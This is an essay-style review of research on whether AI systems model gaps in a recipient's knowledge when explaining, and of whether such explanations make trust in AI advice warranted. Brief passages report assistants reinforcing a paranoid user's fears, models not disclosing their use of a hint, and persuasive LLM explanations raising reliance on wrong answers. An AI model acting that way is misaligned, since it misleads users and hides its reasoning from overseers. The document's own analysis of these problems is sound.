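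Recent models have clearly overcome some of the failures of 2023. GPT-3.5 recognised a character's ignorance in barely a third of the SimpleToM stories, while all the recent frontier models that Gu and colleagues tested did so in over 95%. At least one frontier model can also act on a partner's ignorance when told that the partner is ignorant. Models have improved less steadily at using ignorance without a prompt. GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview at predicting behaviour, and worse than DeepSeek-R1 on both of the harder questions. Later models may well have closed the gap between recognising ignorance and using it, since a one-line reminder greatly narrowed it in models from 2024.

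### Writing for a stated reader

An explainer could also write for a type of reader instead of modeling an individual's beliefs. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to answer each of 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

In the first study, people acting as teachers read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and judged which readers each one would suit, without seeing the intended level. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority decided. The result matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the explanations struck the judges as written for high school. For comparison, the researchers had also found explanations on the web for 40 questions, taking the simplest from a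 forum called Explain Like I'm Five and the hardest from research papers. Those matched the intended level 79% of the time.

The comparison slightly favors the human side, because two researchers searched independently and then agreed on the best text, while GPT-4 had one attempt. A passage from a journal is also easy to recognize as one. But the readability scores, which involve no human judges, show the same weakness. On a standard formula in which higher means easier, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduates, and individual scores typically varied by about 14 points around each average. Even the explanations for elementary school were at a level usually associated with the last years of high school. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the three averages were 34, 35 and 31. The models did write longer answers with rarer words for more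 educated readers, so they responded to the instruction, but their answers stayed too close to a middle level of difficulty.

This may be because GPT-4 sometimes wrote for a question's usual audience instead of the reader it had been given. Some of its answers for graduates or high-school readers came across as elementary, and these tended to be answers to questions resembling those posted on Explain Like I'm Five.

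In the second study, participants read an explanation and said whether it introduced a concept they had not known and, if so, whether they could connect it to something they already knew. Joshi and colleagues counted an explanation as informative only if both answers were yes, which is close to a questionnaire version of the gap claim. Participants who learned nothing new then got the next harder version of the explanation, and those who could not connect the new concept got the next easier one.

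Participants found GPT-4's explanations informative about 20% less often, in relative terms, than explanations from the web, even though Joshi and colleagues had used only explanations that the judges in the first study had placed at the right level. The explanations served participants with little schooling best. For physics graduates, only 19% of the questions had an explanation that was both informative and written for their level. All of these results come from participants' own reports, and nobody tested what they had learned. A reader with a false belief might also report that a good correction "did not connect" with anything.

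The human studies used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, with a single prompt and no follow-up questions, so the 50% figure is best read as a result for an older model. A newer model may match the requested education level far more reliably. It would still not be much closer to the ability an explainer needs, because someone has to tell it the level, and the level is only weak evidence of what the recipient does not know. The doctor in the clinic and a patient who teaches medieval history may both have doctorates but know very different amounts about medicine. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that real learners fall along a continuum and that education is only a proxy for what they need to know.

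### Estimates of the user inside the model

A model may also form an estimate of its user without being asked and without mentioning it. An early prototype looked for such estimates in Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers used *linear probes*, which are about the simplest tool for reading them. A probe calculates

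s = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. One fits w and b on conversations in which the user's trait is already known, so that s comes out high for, say, users with a university education. With probes like this the researchers found approximate representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They put the estimates on a dashboard beside the chat, where users could see what the system took them to be and change it.

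A successful probe shows that a model contains information about its user, but changing that information and checking whether the answers change gives better evidence that the model uses it. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a *decoder*, a second model that uses an assistant's activations to describe its assumptions about the user. To show why this matters, they give the example of an assistant that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoder was more accurate than asking the assistant directly, worked in new contexts, and predicted how the assistant's behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internal workings. The last result makes it likely that these assumptions influence what the assistant says.

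*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a related tool, in which an encoder reduces a model's activations to a small number of active concepts and a decoder answers questions from them. This tool also recovered user attributes better than direct questioning did, and it revealed facts that models failed to report about themselves, such as their use of a hint to reach an answer. The clinic's designers therefore can't find out what their system assumes about a patient just by asking it. The same readings could also help someone who wanted the system to exploit what it had inferred about the patient.

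But these tools mostly read out traits, which are stereotypes like those EDGE started from in the early 1990s. Suppose that 70% of university graduates know that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. A system that correctly identifies the patient as a graduate and assumes that she knows this still has a 30% chance of being wrong. Asking her one question would be more informative, because with the slip and guess rates from the doctors' course, a right answer would raise the estimated probability that she knows from 0.7 to 0.91, and a wrong answer would lower it to 0.23.

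A model of the specific gaps in a recipient's knowledge can also be written in plain language and kept outside the network. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one language model reads a student's past answers and writes a summary of what the student knows, and another model works from that summary. A teacher can edit the summary, add facts that the answers don't reveal, or tell the first model what to look for. The summary can describe a gap such as "groups painkillers by where she buys them" without a predefined variable, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing can find only the gaps its designer gave it variables for.

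Language models may not write accurate summaries of this kind. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that they follow a learner's changing knowledge less well than knowledge tracing, which has explicit terms for practice and forgetting, and that further training does not remove the problem. Its claim that they lack any mechanism for this may be too strong, since a language model can at least reread the whole conversation. But the low DynToM scores also suggest that small models have this difficulty. A tutoring program could combine the two methods, using knowledge tracing to maintain the probabilities and a language model to suggest which gaps to track.

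### Noticing a gap that nobody has stated

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, warn against four misconceptions: that theory of mind is a single module one can add to a system, that every social interaction requires an advanced form of it, that it is the same in everyone, and that current systems already have it. They deliberately state each misconception in exaggerated form, then qualify it.

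One criticism of theory-of-mind tests for language models is that most of them put the model in the position of an observer. Training data are full of descriptions of social life from the outside, in novels and on internet forums, and answering questions about a scene is different from taking part in it. In one study, performance dropped sharply when models had to follow individual perspectives through a dialogue. In another, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and a Llama model did much worse with a situation in the first person than with the same situation told as a story. Children's scores on false-belief tests correlate with other milestones in social development. Nobody has established anything comparable for language models, so a model that scores high may not do as well in a conversation.

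The warning dates from February 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results as a player in the word game weaken it somewhat for the best models. The word game is still very different from a conversation. At a 2026 workshop on theory of mind for AI (proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues as *ToM4AI 2026*, 2026), the psychologist Geoff Bird called for abandoning inadequate tests and said that generalizing across contexts is the core of the ability.

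The misconception about advanced theory of mind bears more directly on the claim that an explainer must model what the recipient does not know. Van der Meulen and colleagues point out that people rely on scripts and habits in most exchanges and start reasoning about each other's minds when something goes wrong. They recommend that AI systems do the same. The clinic's system could print its standard text for everybody and reason about the patient's beliefs only when a reply does not fit, such as "But I buy it at the supermarket." It would then need a way to recognize such a reply, which is most of the difficulty.

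SAMI, a system that introduces students in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech to one another, has made such mistakes with real users. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe it in the volume that Alon and colleagues edited. SAMI has served more than 11,000 people over ten semesters, and it builds a profile of each from a short post introducing themselves. If somebody writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, it may record Seoul as their home and recommend the wrong people. Because students often asked for corrections, Kim and colleagues designed a second layer that traces a mistake to the step that caused it, changes the record and tells the student what it changed.

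The students could ask because a wrong city is easy to spot. But when a system's explanation wrongly assumes that a patient understands her blood test, she will notice only that she doesn't quite follow a sentence.

A test closer to what explaining requires could borrow from the helpdesk experiment. Researchers would measure what each patient knows and wrongly believes about painkillers, withhold the results from the model, and have the patient talk with it. Afterwards the model would list the gaps and errors it inferred in the patient's knowledge, and the patient would say which drugs she would now buy. The list would show whether the model had identified her gaps and errors, and her choices would show whether it had addressed them. Some patients should be people who say "I see, thank you" whether or not they have understood.

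## Studies of people who receive explanations fitted to them

The helpdesk experiment had a comparison group that studies of AI explanations usually lack. Some of its experts saw the same form as everybody else, but with ratings that belonged to other people. An experimenter could test an AI system in a similar way by showing each patient an explanation that the system chose for another patient. These swapped explanations would have the same style and, on average, the same length as the originals. If patients learned just as much from each other's explanations as from their own, the recipient model would have added nothing.

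None of the experiments in this section made that swap. Some compared a chosen explanation with a random one of the same kind, which tests whether the choice matters but not whether it fits the person. Others compared it with a different kind of explanation or with none, so a better result could come from clearer wording or more interaction. Some studies measured what people understood, while others asked how satisfied they were.

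### People expect the AI to decide as they would

To correct someone's beliefs about an AI system, an explainer needs some idea of what those beliefs are. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* reports a study of this with 631 people recruited online. Each saw 150 images and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had labeled 50 of the images correctly and 100 incorrectly. Nobody told the participants whether their guesses were correct.

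One group of 76 people got no explanation. Another group of 66 saw four example pictures, two for each label, with heat maps marking the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classifier.

| Pictures | Correct guesses, no explanation | Correct guesses, full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All 150 | 49.8% | 55.0% |

When predicting the classifier's label without an explanation, people mostly chose the label they thought was true. They projected their own judgement onto the classifier, more strongly when the objects were familiar. Familiarity made them better at predicting the classifier's right answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. This projection resembles the experts' curse of knowledge. In the clinic, a doctor who would worry about a patient's kidneys may assume that the system's warning is about them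 too, even if the patient's age alone triggered it. She does not notice the assumption, so she has no reason to ask what triggered the warning.

The explanations made people expect mistakes more often, which helped in this experiment because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the pictures. If people responded the same way to a classifier that was right nine times in ten, the explanations would lower their share of correct guesses from 80% to about 75%. Explanations would help overall only if the classifier was wrong on more than about 36% of the pictures. The 5-point gain is good evidence that explanations can weaken projection, but it does not show that they would improve people's predictions of a system accurate enough to use.

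Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to predict what people would conclude from a particular heat map. According to their theory, people compare the map with the parts of the picture that they themselves would point to in support of each label. Let x be the picture, e the heat map, c a label and e_c the parts that people would point to for that label. Then

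P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(λ × sim(e, e_c)).

P(c | x) is how likely people think the label is before they see the map. The similarity, sim, runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much it counts.

In one of their trials, the classifier had labelled a picture of a toaster "quill". Suppose that 80% of people expect "toaster" before they see the map, and the rest expect "quill". Suppose also that the map's similarity is 0.4 to the parts they would point to for "toaster" and 0.8 to the parts for "quill", and that λ is 5. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(5 × (0.8 − 0.4)), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:4 to 7.4:4, so about 65% of people should now predict "quill".

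Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures. Forty-one people guessed the classifier's labels without maps, and their guesses supplied the starting expectations. Another 46 people guessed with maps. Two further groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the parts they thought mattered for each label. Across the pictures, the theory's predictions correlated with people's guesses at 0.86.

Some of that success comes from the starting expectations, which would predict many of the guesses even if the maps had no effect. By the reported averages, the theory accounted for roughly two fifths of the change the maps made, measured by squared error. This is still useful because people predicted the classifier worse with a map than without one on 33 of the 89 pictures. A system that could identify such maps in advance could leave them out, but Yang and colleagues used their theory only to predict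 people's guesses, not to choose maps.

### Choosing an explanation or picking one at random

The 2021 experiment chose explanations using a model of the recipient. This was a modified version of the classifier that stood in for a person who had seen only the four example pictures. For each trial, the program searched for examples that would lead this stand-in to the classifier's label. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* reports that categories difficult for the classifier tended to be difficult for participants too, which makes the stand-in more plausible.

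To test whether the choice of examples mattered, the experimenters compared people who saw helpful sets with people who saw sets picked for another purpose. Both kinds of set had four pictures, so neither group got a longer or richer explanation. Among the 419 people who saw examples, helpful sets roughly doubled the odds of a correct guess when the classifier was right but made no reliable difference when it was wrong. Seeing examples at all, helpful or not, had no reliable effect.

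This comparison comes closer to isolating the recipient model than the one between a full explanation and none, but part of the advantage may come from bad examples in the comparison group. The experimenters called the comparison sets random, but they had spread them evenly from ones that should strongly mislead the stand-in to ones that should strongly help it. At least two in five should have led it to the wrong label. Everybody in the helpful group also saw the same examples, so the experiment tested a model of people in general and could not show whether fitting examples to individuals would add anything.

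*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system designed to fit its explanations to the individual user. The system explains an image classifier's answers with *fault-lines*, the smallest sets of features that would have to be added or removed to change the answer. For example, the classifier would call a goat a sheep if the picture gained wool and lost the beard and horns. When there are many possible labels, the system can't show every contrast, so it has to choose. Given a picture of a woman, it should show a contrast with a deer to a user who doubts that the classifier can recognize people at all, and a contrast with a man to a user who doubts only that it can tell women from men.

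Participants studied 25 pictures with explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for eight new pictures without explanations. Akula and colleagues call the result "justified trust", but it measures how well people can predict the classifier, which is a form of understanding. Each group had either 12 people with no background in the field or five people with experience training image classifiers.

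Non-experts scored 21% with no explanation and 51% with the best rival method. Fault-lines raised the score to 69% when the system picked them at random and to 72% when it picked them with the recipient model. So about 48 of the 51 points gained came from the form of the explanation and 3 from the recipient model. Akula and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other classifiers.

| Classifier and participants | Fault-lines picked at random | Fault-lines picked with a recipient model | Difference |
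|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, non-experts | 69.1% | 72.1% | 3.0 points |
| VGG-16, experts | 70.5% | 74.5% | 4.0 points |
| ResNet-50, non-experts | 54.2% | 58.3% | 4.1 points |
| ResNet-50, experts | 54.9% | 56.0% | 1.1 points |
| PACNet, non-experts | 53.8% | 54.8% | 1.0 points |
| PACNet, experts | 57.0% | 59.8% | 2.8 points |

All six differences favour the recipient model. If it had no effect, six differences would all point the same way only about one time in 32. But the groups were small, with four non-experts or two experts in each ResNet-50 group, and the average difference is less than 3 points. If a person's score is the share of eight pictures they got right, one picture is worth 12.5 points, so the average difference is about a quarter of a picture per person. An experiment with eight pictures would need around 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point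 difference. The standard deviations in the paper, often only 1 or 2 points, are smaller than scores out of eight could produce, so they don't show that the averages are precise despite the small groups.

The system may also have known little about each user. Akula and colleagues trained its method of choosing explanations on 15 people. The system earned a reward when a user answered a question about the classifier correctly, and a larger one when this took fewer explanations. It learned which contrast usually works best for each label, and during a dialogue it mainly tracks which labels have already been covered. This resembles the curriculum script of Putnam's teachers more than a diagnosis of one person's doubts. A fixed list of good contrasts for everybody might have worked as well. Showing users the fault-lines chosen for somebody else would have settled this question, which a comparison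 with random fault-lines cannot do.

An earlier experiment in the same paper used a more detailed recipient model. Users saw a blurred picture of a person and had to work out, for instance, whether the person was running. They could ask questions, and the system answered by making small parts of the picture sharp. After each answer, it updated its estimate of what the user could see. Users later predicted which body parts the system would detect in new pictures. Those who had received its explanations did significantly better than people who saw only the answers to the task, with or without heat maps. The three groups had 120 participants in total, so this result is less fragile. But the other groups had no dialogue and learned less about how the system detects body parts, and either difference could explain why they did worse.

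### Explaining when a partner goes wrong

A model of the recipient can also help a system decide when to explain. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) had people work with a robot in a virtual kitchen to slice apples, put the slices in a juicer and deliver the juice. The robot worked out the fastest way to divide the work and estimated from the person's movements what they were trying to do. When the person seemed unlikely to be following the same plan, the robot explained what each of them should be doing and showed what the next action would change.

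In a second group, the robot offered explanations whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds. Gao and colleagues took this figure from a trial in which people could ask for help when they were stuck. The third group got no explanations. Because the first two groups received the same kind of explanation, comparing them is a fairly direct test of the recipient model, though an imperfect one because the study did not keep the number of explanations equal.

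The experiment was too small to show much. The analysis included only 27 people, with ten in each of the two groups that got explanations and seven in the group that got none. The time teams took to prepare the first order did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.152), and neither did the time for the second (p = 0.658). Gao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the recipient model made people faster on the first order. They cite a comparison with the group that got no explanations, reporting p = 0.044 from a test that corrects for comparing several groups. Such a test cannot give a value that low when the overall result is p = 0.152. The difference between explaining at a mismatch and explaining after inactivity was not significant either (p = 0.120).

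Two more people in the group without explanations got lost and never finished. Gao and colleagues excluded them, which probably made that group look faster than it was. Their failure to finish may be the best evidence that explanations helped, but it doesn't show whether the recipient model improved the timing of the explanations.

People did rate the robot as more helpful when it used the recipient model than when it waited for inactivity (p < 0.01), possibly because an explanation feels more relevant just after they have done something unexpected. But a study with groups of ten can miss even a large effect on speed, so failing to find one does not prove that the timing was useless.

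The robot's model detected that the person had a different plan but did not identify the reason. The person might have had another goal, performed the wrong action or failed to realize that an action required some preparation. Gao and colleagues considered behaviour too ambiguous to distinguish these causes, so each explanation covered all of them. All participants had learned in advance which actions the task required, so they had less to learn from the explanations.

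In model reconciliation, a system corrects a person's model of its task where that model differs from the system's own. Chakraborti and colleagues gave students a map and a plan and had them explain the plan to a teammate whose map was different, to test whether people naturally explain a plan by correcting the other person's map. The study did not measure whether anyone understood the explanations.

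*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) dropped the assumption that the system already has the person's model. Its system learned to predict which steps of a robot's plan would puzzle people after they had read various explanations. The researchers showed 45 online workers explanatory messages from a set of seven to test whether people's reactions were regular enough to learn from. They deliberately left out differences in what the workers knew, and asked only whether people with similar backgrounds would react too differently. Neither study compared corrections chosen for different people.

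### What people can work out from an explanation

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model (CoXAM), a simulated user with limited memory and patience. Model reconciliation, by contrast, treats people as perfect reasoners.

The study examined two common ways to explain an AI system that uses a table of numbers. *Weights* are the amounts to multiply each number by before adding the results. *Rules* form a tree of questions, such as whether the alcohol content is above some threshold, and the answers lead to a prediction. Both explanations contain the necessary facts, but the recipient still has to make the inference.

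Rawshan and colleagues identified seven strategies among 24 students who thought aloud as they used these explanations. Some students did approximate arithmetic with the weights, for example, while others looked for the most influential properties. CoXAM can use any of these strategies. It chooses the one that best balances accuracy and speed, and it can forget parts of an explanation it has read.

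Rawshan and colleagues then compared CoXAM with 340 people who made 27,600 decisions about AI systems that classified wines or mushrooms. They had to predict the AI's output or change one property so that the output would change. Weights helped more with the wines, and rules with the mushrooms, where the relation between properties and outputs was less linear. People also found rules harder to remember than to read, and predicted the AI's output less accurately once the rules were out of sight. CoXAM reproduced most of these patterns and matched people's decisions better than several standard machine-learning models did.

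This is evidence that it can be useful to model what recipients can do with an explanation, as well as what they know. A patient who has to remember an explanation in the supermarket needs a different one from a doctor who can keep it open on a screen. But CoXAM did not choose the explanations for the 340 people, so the study does not show that they would have understood more with explanations it chose.

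Other results suggest which facts about a person could help a system choose an explanation. In the 2021 experiment with picture labels, examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the classifier had labelled correctly. Someone who cannot tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from pictures of each. Heat maps were better at exposing mistakes in familiar categories, probably because people have to know what a barn looks like to notice that the classifier is relying on the weathervane. A system could therefore show examples to people who do not know dog breeds and heat maps to people who do.

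Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology*, similarly found that explanations helped more when people had little confidence in their own judgement. They had 4,302 online workers decide whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Some got no AI prediction, some a prediction alone, and some a prediction with an explanation.

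Neither experiment used these differences to choose an explanation. The familiarity scores in the 2021 experiment came from seven people who were not participants. Testing the idea would require measuring how well each participant knows dogs, then giving half of them the kind of explanation that fits their knowledge and the other half the kind that would fit someone else.

### Explanations that people prefer

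Designers often ask people which explanation they like, because this is much easier than testing what they understood. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) used such preferences to evaluate MIND-X, a method for building explanations from users' own ways of thinking. To apply it to fake product reviews, the researchers interviewed ten people about what made a review seem fake to them, such as contradictions, excessive detail or a pushy tone. They then turned these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review as real or fake and explained why.

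They then showed 166 online shoppers six reviews. Each review came with two explanations, the text from ChatGPT and one that highlighted individual words. For one review, the text pointed out that the writer had bought the product both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. The shoppers compared the two explanations on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better).

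People preferred the text on every question, with averages of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. The smallest preference was 0.83, for requiring less mental effort. These preferences are large, but they may all reflect one general impression. The ratings of satisfaction and understandability had an estimated correlation of 0.99, so people hardly distinguished between them.

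The study cannot show that the interviews made the explanations better, because Naveed and colleagues did not include a third explanation, written by ChatGPT at the same length but without the cues from the interviews. People may prefer sentences to coloured words. The two explanations also described different AI systems, because the highlighted words came from a separate classifier. The instructions for the final text asked ChatGPT to make it convincing and trustworthy, which gave it an advantage on two of the qualities that the shoppers rated.

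Naveed and colleagues argue that the advantage depends on the task. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so highlighting should be less informative for them than for tasks in which particular words indicate the answer. This is plausible, but they tested only one task. Repeating the comparison on a task such as recognizing angry messages would show whether the preference shrinks.

Building an explanation from what people believe is also different from filling a gap in what they know. The interviewees found long, polished reviews suspicious, but one of them learned during the interview that fake reviews can also be short and plain. An explanation that relies on the original belief will make sense to people who share it, and may strengthen it where it is wrong. Naveed and colleagues applied MIND-X using a model of how people already judge reviews. To correct people's mistakes, it would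 also need a record of which judgements are unreliable.

Preferences sometimes agree with measured understanding. In a second study in the 2021 paper on picture labels, people slightly preferred examples that the recipient model rated as helpful over random ones, and strongly preferred them over misleading ones. But *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) found a clear disagreement between participants' ratings and objective tests. Participants gave the highest ratings for effectiveness, persuasiveness, satisfaction and trust to explanations that compared a recommended item with their own past choices, while the tests favoured other explanations on both effectiveness and persuasiveness. A designer who relied on the ratings would therefore have overestimated what this kind of personalization achieved.

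Preferences can also differ between groups of recipients. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study of AI explanations in clinical scenarios. Both doctors and people standing in for patients valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the doctors with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome. A clinic could give patients more counterfactuals than it gives doctors without modelling individuals.

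*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* describes two experiments with an AI system that predicted salaries. People who read counterfactual explanations came to believe more strongly that the factors mentioned in them cause higher or lower salaries. The explanations did not justify this, because the system had found only correlations with salary. People who saw the predictions alone did not change their causal beliefs in the same way.

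Suppose the patient's age alone triggered the ibuprofen warning, and the clinic's system tells her that there would have been no warning if she were under 70. The explanation is accurate, and she may find it clear and satisfying. She may also conclude that ibuprofen is safe for her 65-year-old sister, whose kidneys are just as weak.

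## Whether filling gaps makes trust in AI advice warranted

The patient who decides that ibuprofen is safe for her sister has drawn a wrong conclusion from a true explanation. She may also trust the system for a bad reason, such as its kind tone, even after an explanation fills her knowledge gap.

### A test for warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) explains what makes trust in AI warranted. On their account, a person trusts an AI system if they expect it to do a particular thing and accept a risk by depending on it. The doctor might trust the clinic's system to notice weak kidneys but not to choose a dose. Her trust is warranted if it results from the system's ability to notice weak kidneys.

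Their example of unwarranted trust involves an attractive screen design. A company with a large budget may produce both an attractive screen and an accurate model, so people who go by the screen will often end up trusting a good system. Their trust may even be appropriate, meaning that it matches how good the system is. But it is unwarranted because they would trust the system just as much if the model got worse behind the same screen. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

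Jacovi and Miller use their definition to derive a test of whether trust is warranted. A researcher measures how much people trust the system, changes how trustworthy it is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of the original trust was warranted. People also need something at stake, because asking them whether they trust a system with a trivial task does not measure trust. The clinic could run this test on recorded cases, with doctors who earn money for each correct decision.

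A system's reasoning or its behaviour can warrant trust. *Intrinsic trust* requires people to understand how the system actually reasons and find that this matches what they already expect of good reasoning. *Extrinsic trust* comes from evidence about performance, such as the two years of patient outcomes that the engineer compared with the system's warnings.

Filling gaps could help with intrinsic trust. Jacovi and Miller point out that laypeople will not have intrinsic trust in even a simple, readable model if the task needs expert knowledge, because they do not know what good reasoning about the task looks like. A patient who has learned what kidneys do has some standard for judging the system's reason. This is probably the best argument that filling gaps makes trust warranted. However, if the system supplies both the standard and the reason, a mistake in one may hide a mistake in the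 other. A leaflet from her pharmacist would be a more independent source of that standard.

### Better decisions without warranted trust

Suppose the clinic's system gives yes-or-no advice about whether a drug is safe for a patient, and is right 80% of the time. Doctors who reject the advice do the opposite. Doctors who accept 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice decide correctly in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. The table compares them with doctors who respond in other ways.

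| Doctors' response | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62% | 30% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 90% | 90% | 74% | 10% |
| Explanation that helps them tell right from wrong | 90% | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Accepting everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The persuasive explanation improves the doctors' decisions by 12 points, although they now catch only a third as many of the system's errors. This is not a quirk of the numbers. Let p be the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that doctors accept, and w the share of wrong advice that they accept. Their share of correct decisions is

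pr + (1 − p)(1 − w).

Suppose people choose between two options with advice from a system that is right with probability p. If an explanation raises their chance of following the advice by d, whether the advice is right or wrong, the share of correct decisions changes by (2p − 1)d. Persuasion alone therefore improves decisions whenever the system is right more than half the time, so an experiment that reports only better decisions cannot show that people's trust is warranted.

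We can use the same numbers for a rough version of Jacovi and Miller's check. The doctors accept w + p(r − w) of the advice. Suppose the engineer secretly lowers the system's accuracy from 80% to 60%. Doctors who accept 90% of all advice, right or wrong, still accept 90%. Doctors who accept 90% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice go from accepting 80% of all advice to accepting 70%. Acceptance falls by the drop in accuracy multiplied by r − w, which we can call the doctors' *discrimination*.

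This shortcut assumes that the new errors look like the old ones and that doctors do not learn about the decline another way. Doctors can also recognize wrong advice from their own medical knowledge, so researchers have to compare how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice with and without the explanation.

### Experiments on explanations and reliance

An explanation can raise people's confidence in answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o were right. In one part of the study, some participants saw answers with a long explanation, typically about 60 to 115 words, while others saw a short explanation or only a statement of how sure the model was. People were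 more confident in answers with longer explanations. However, the rate at which they gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement, where guessing would give 0.5.

The models' explanations left out information about how reliable their answers were. On the same measure, the probabilities that the models computed for their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's computed confidence. In those cases, people were better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, although they did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately. The gap that mattered here was in what people knew about the system, and the same three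 phrases were used for everyone.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the advice. They gave 27 students visual puzzles to solve, first alone, then with an AI system's answer, and then with an explanation of that answer as well. The students' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

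*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with yes-or-no advice, as in the clinic example. The 320 participants made predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with advice from GPT-4o that was right about 70% of the time. They followed the advice more often when it came with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but their accuracy did not change reliably. The most persuasive explanations seemed to increase reliance less than the neutral ones did.

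In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. This is better evidence of a problem than the unchanged accuracy, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a small improvement. If advice is right 70% of the time, accepting it 5 percentage points more often would improve accuracy by only 2 points.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) separately report how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. They had high-school graduates judge DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each correct judgment. The last column of the table is the first percentage minus the second.

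| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the model's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

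Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker claim, because one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers only. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments from a group of 25 people, so even a 10-point difference could be due to chance.

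Arguments against an answer are still interesting because they fill a gap that most explanations leave. Someone deciding whether to follow advice may lack reasons to doubt it as well as reasons to accept it. An explainer who looks only for what keeps the recipient from accepting the advice will find only the missing reasons to accept it.

### Advice that people can check

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. Four groups had help from an AI system that was right on six of the ten. Students who saw explanations written by a language model rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the system's probability for each option. The differences between the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The advice also came from different models in these two groups, so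 the students had different errors to catch.

The pattern reversed with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students worked with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was again right on six of ten questions.

| What students saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
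| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone could not have produced this result, because it would have made students correct fewer errors. The students also did better than the AI system alone. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrected errors as for overall accuracy, so the reliability of the first difference is unclear, but the gain in accuracy is large. This result supports the trust claim more than any other here.

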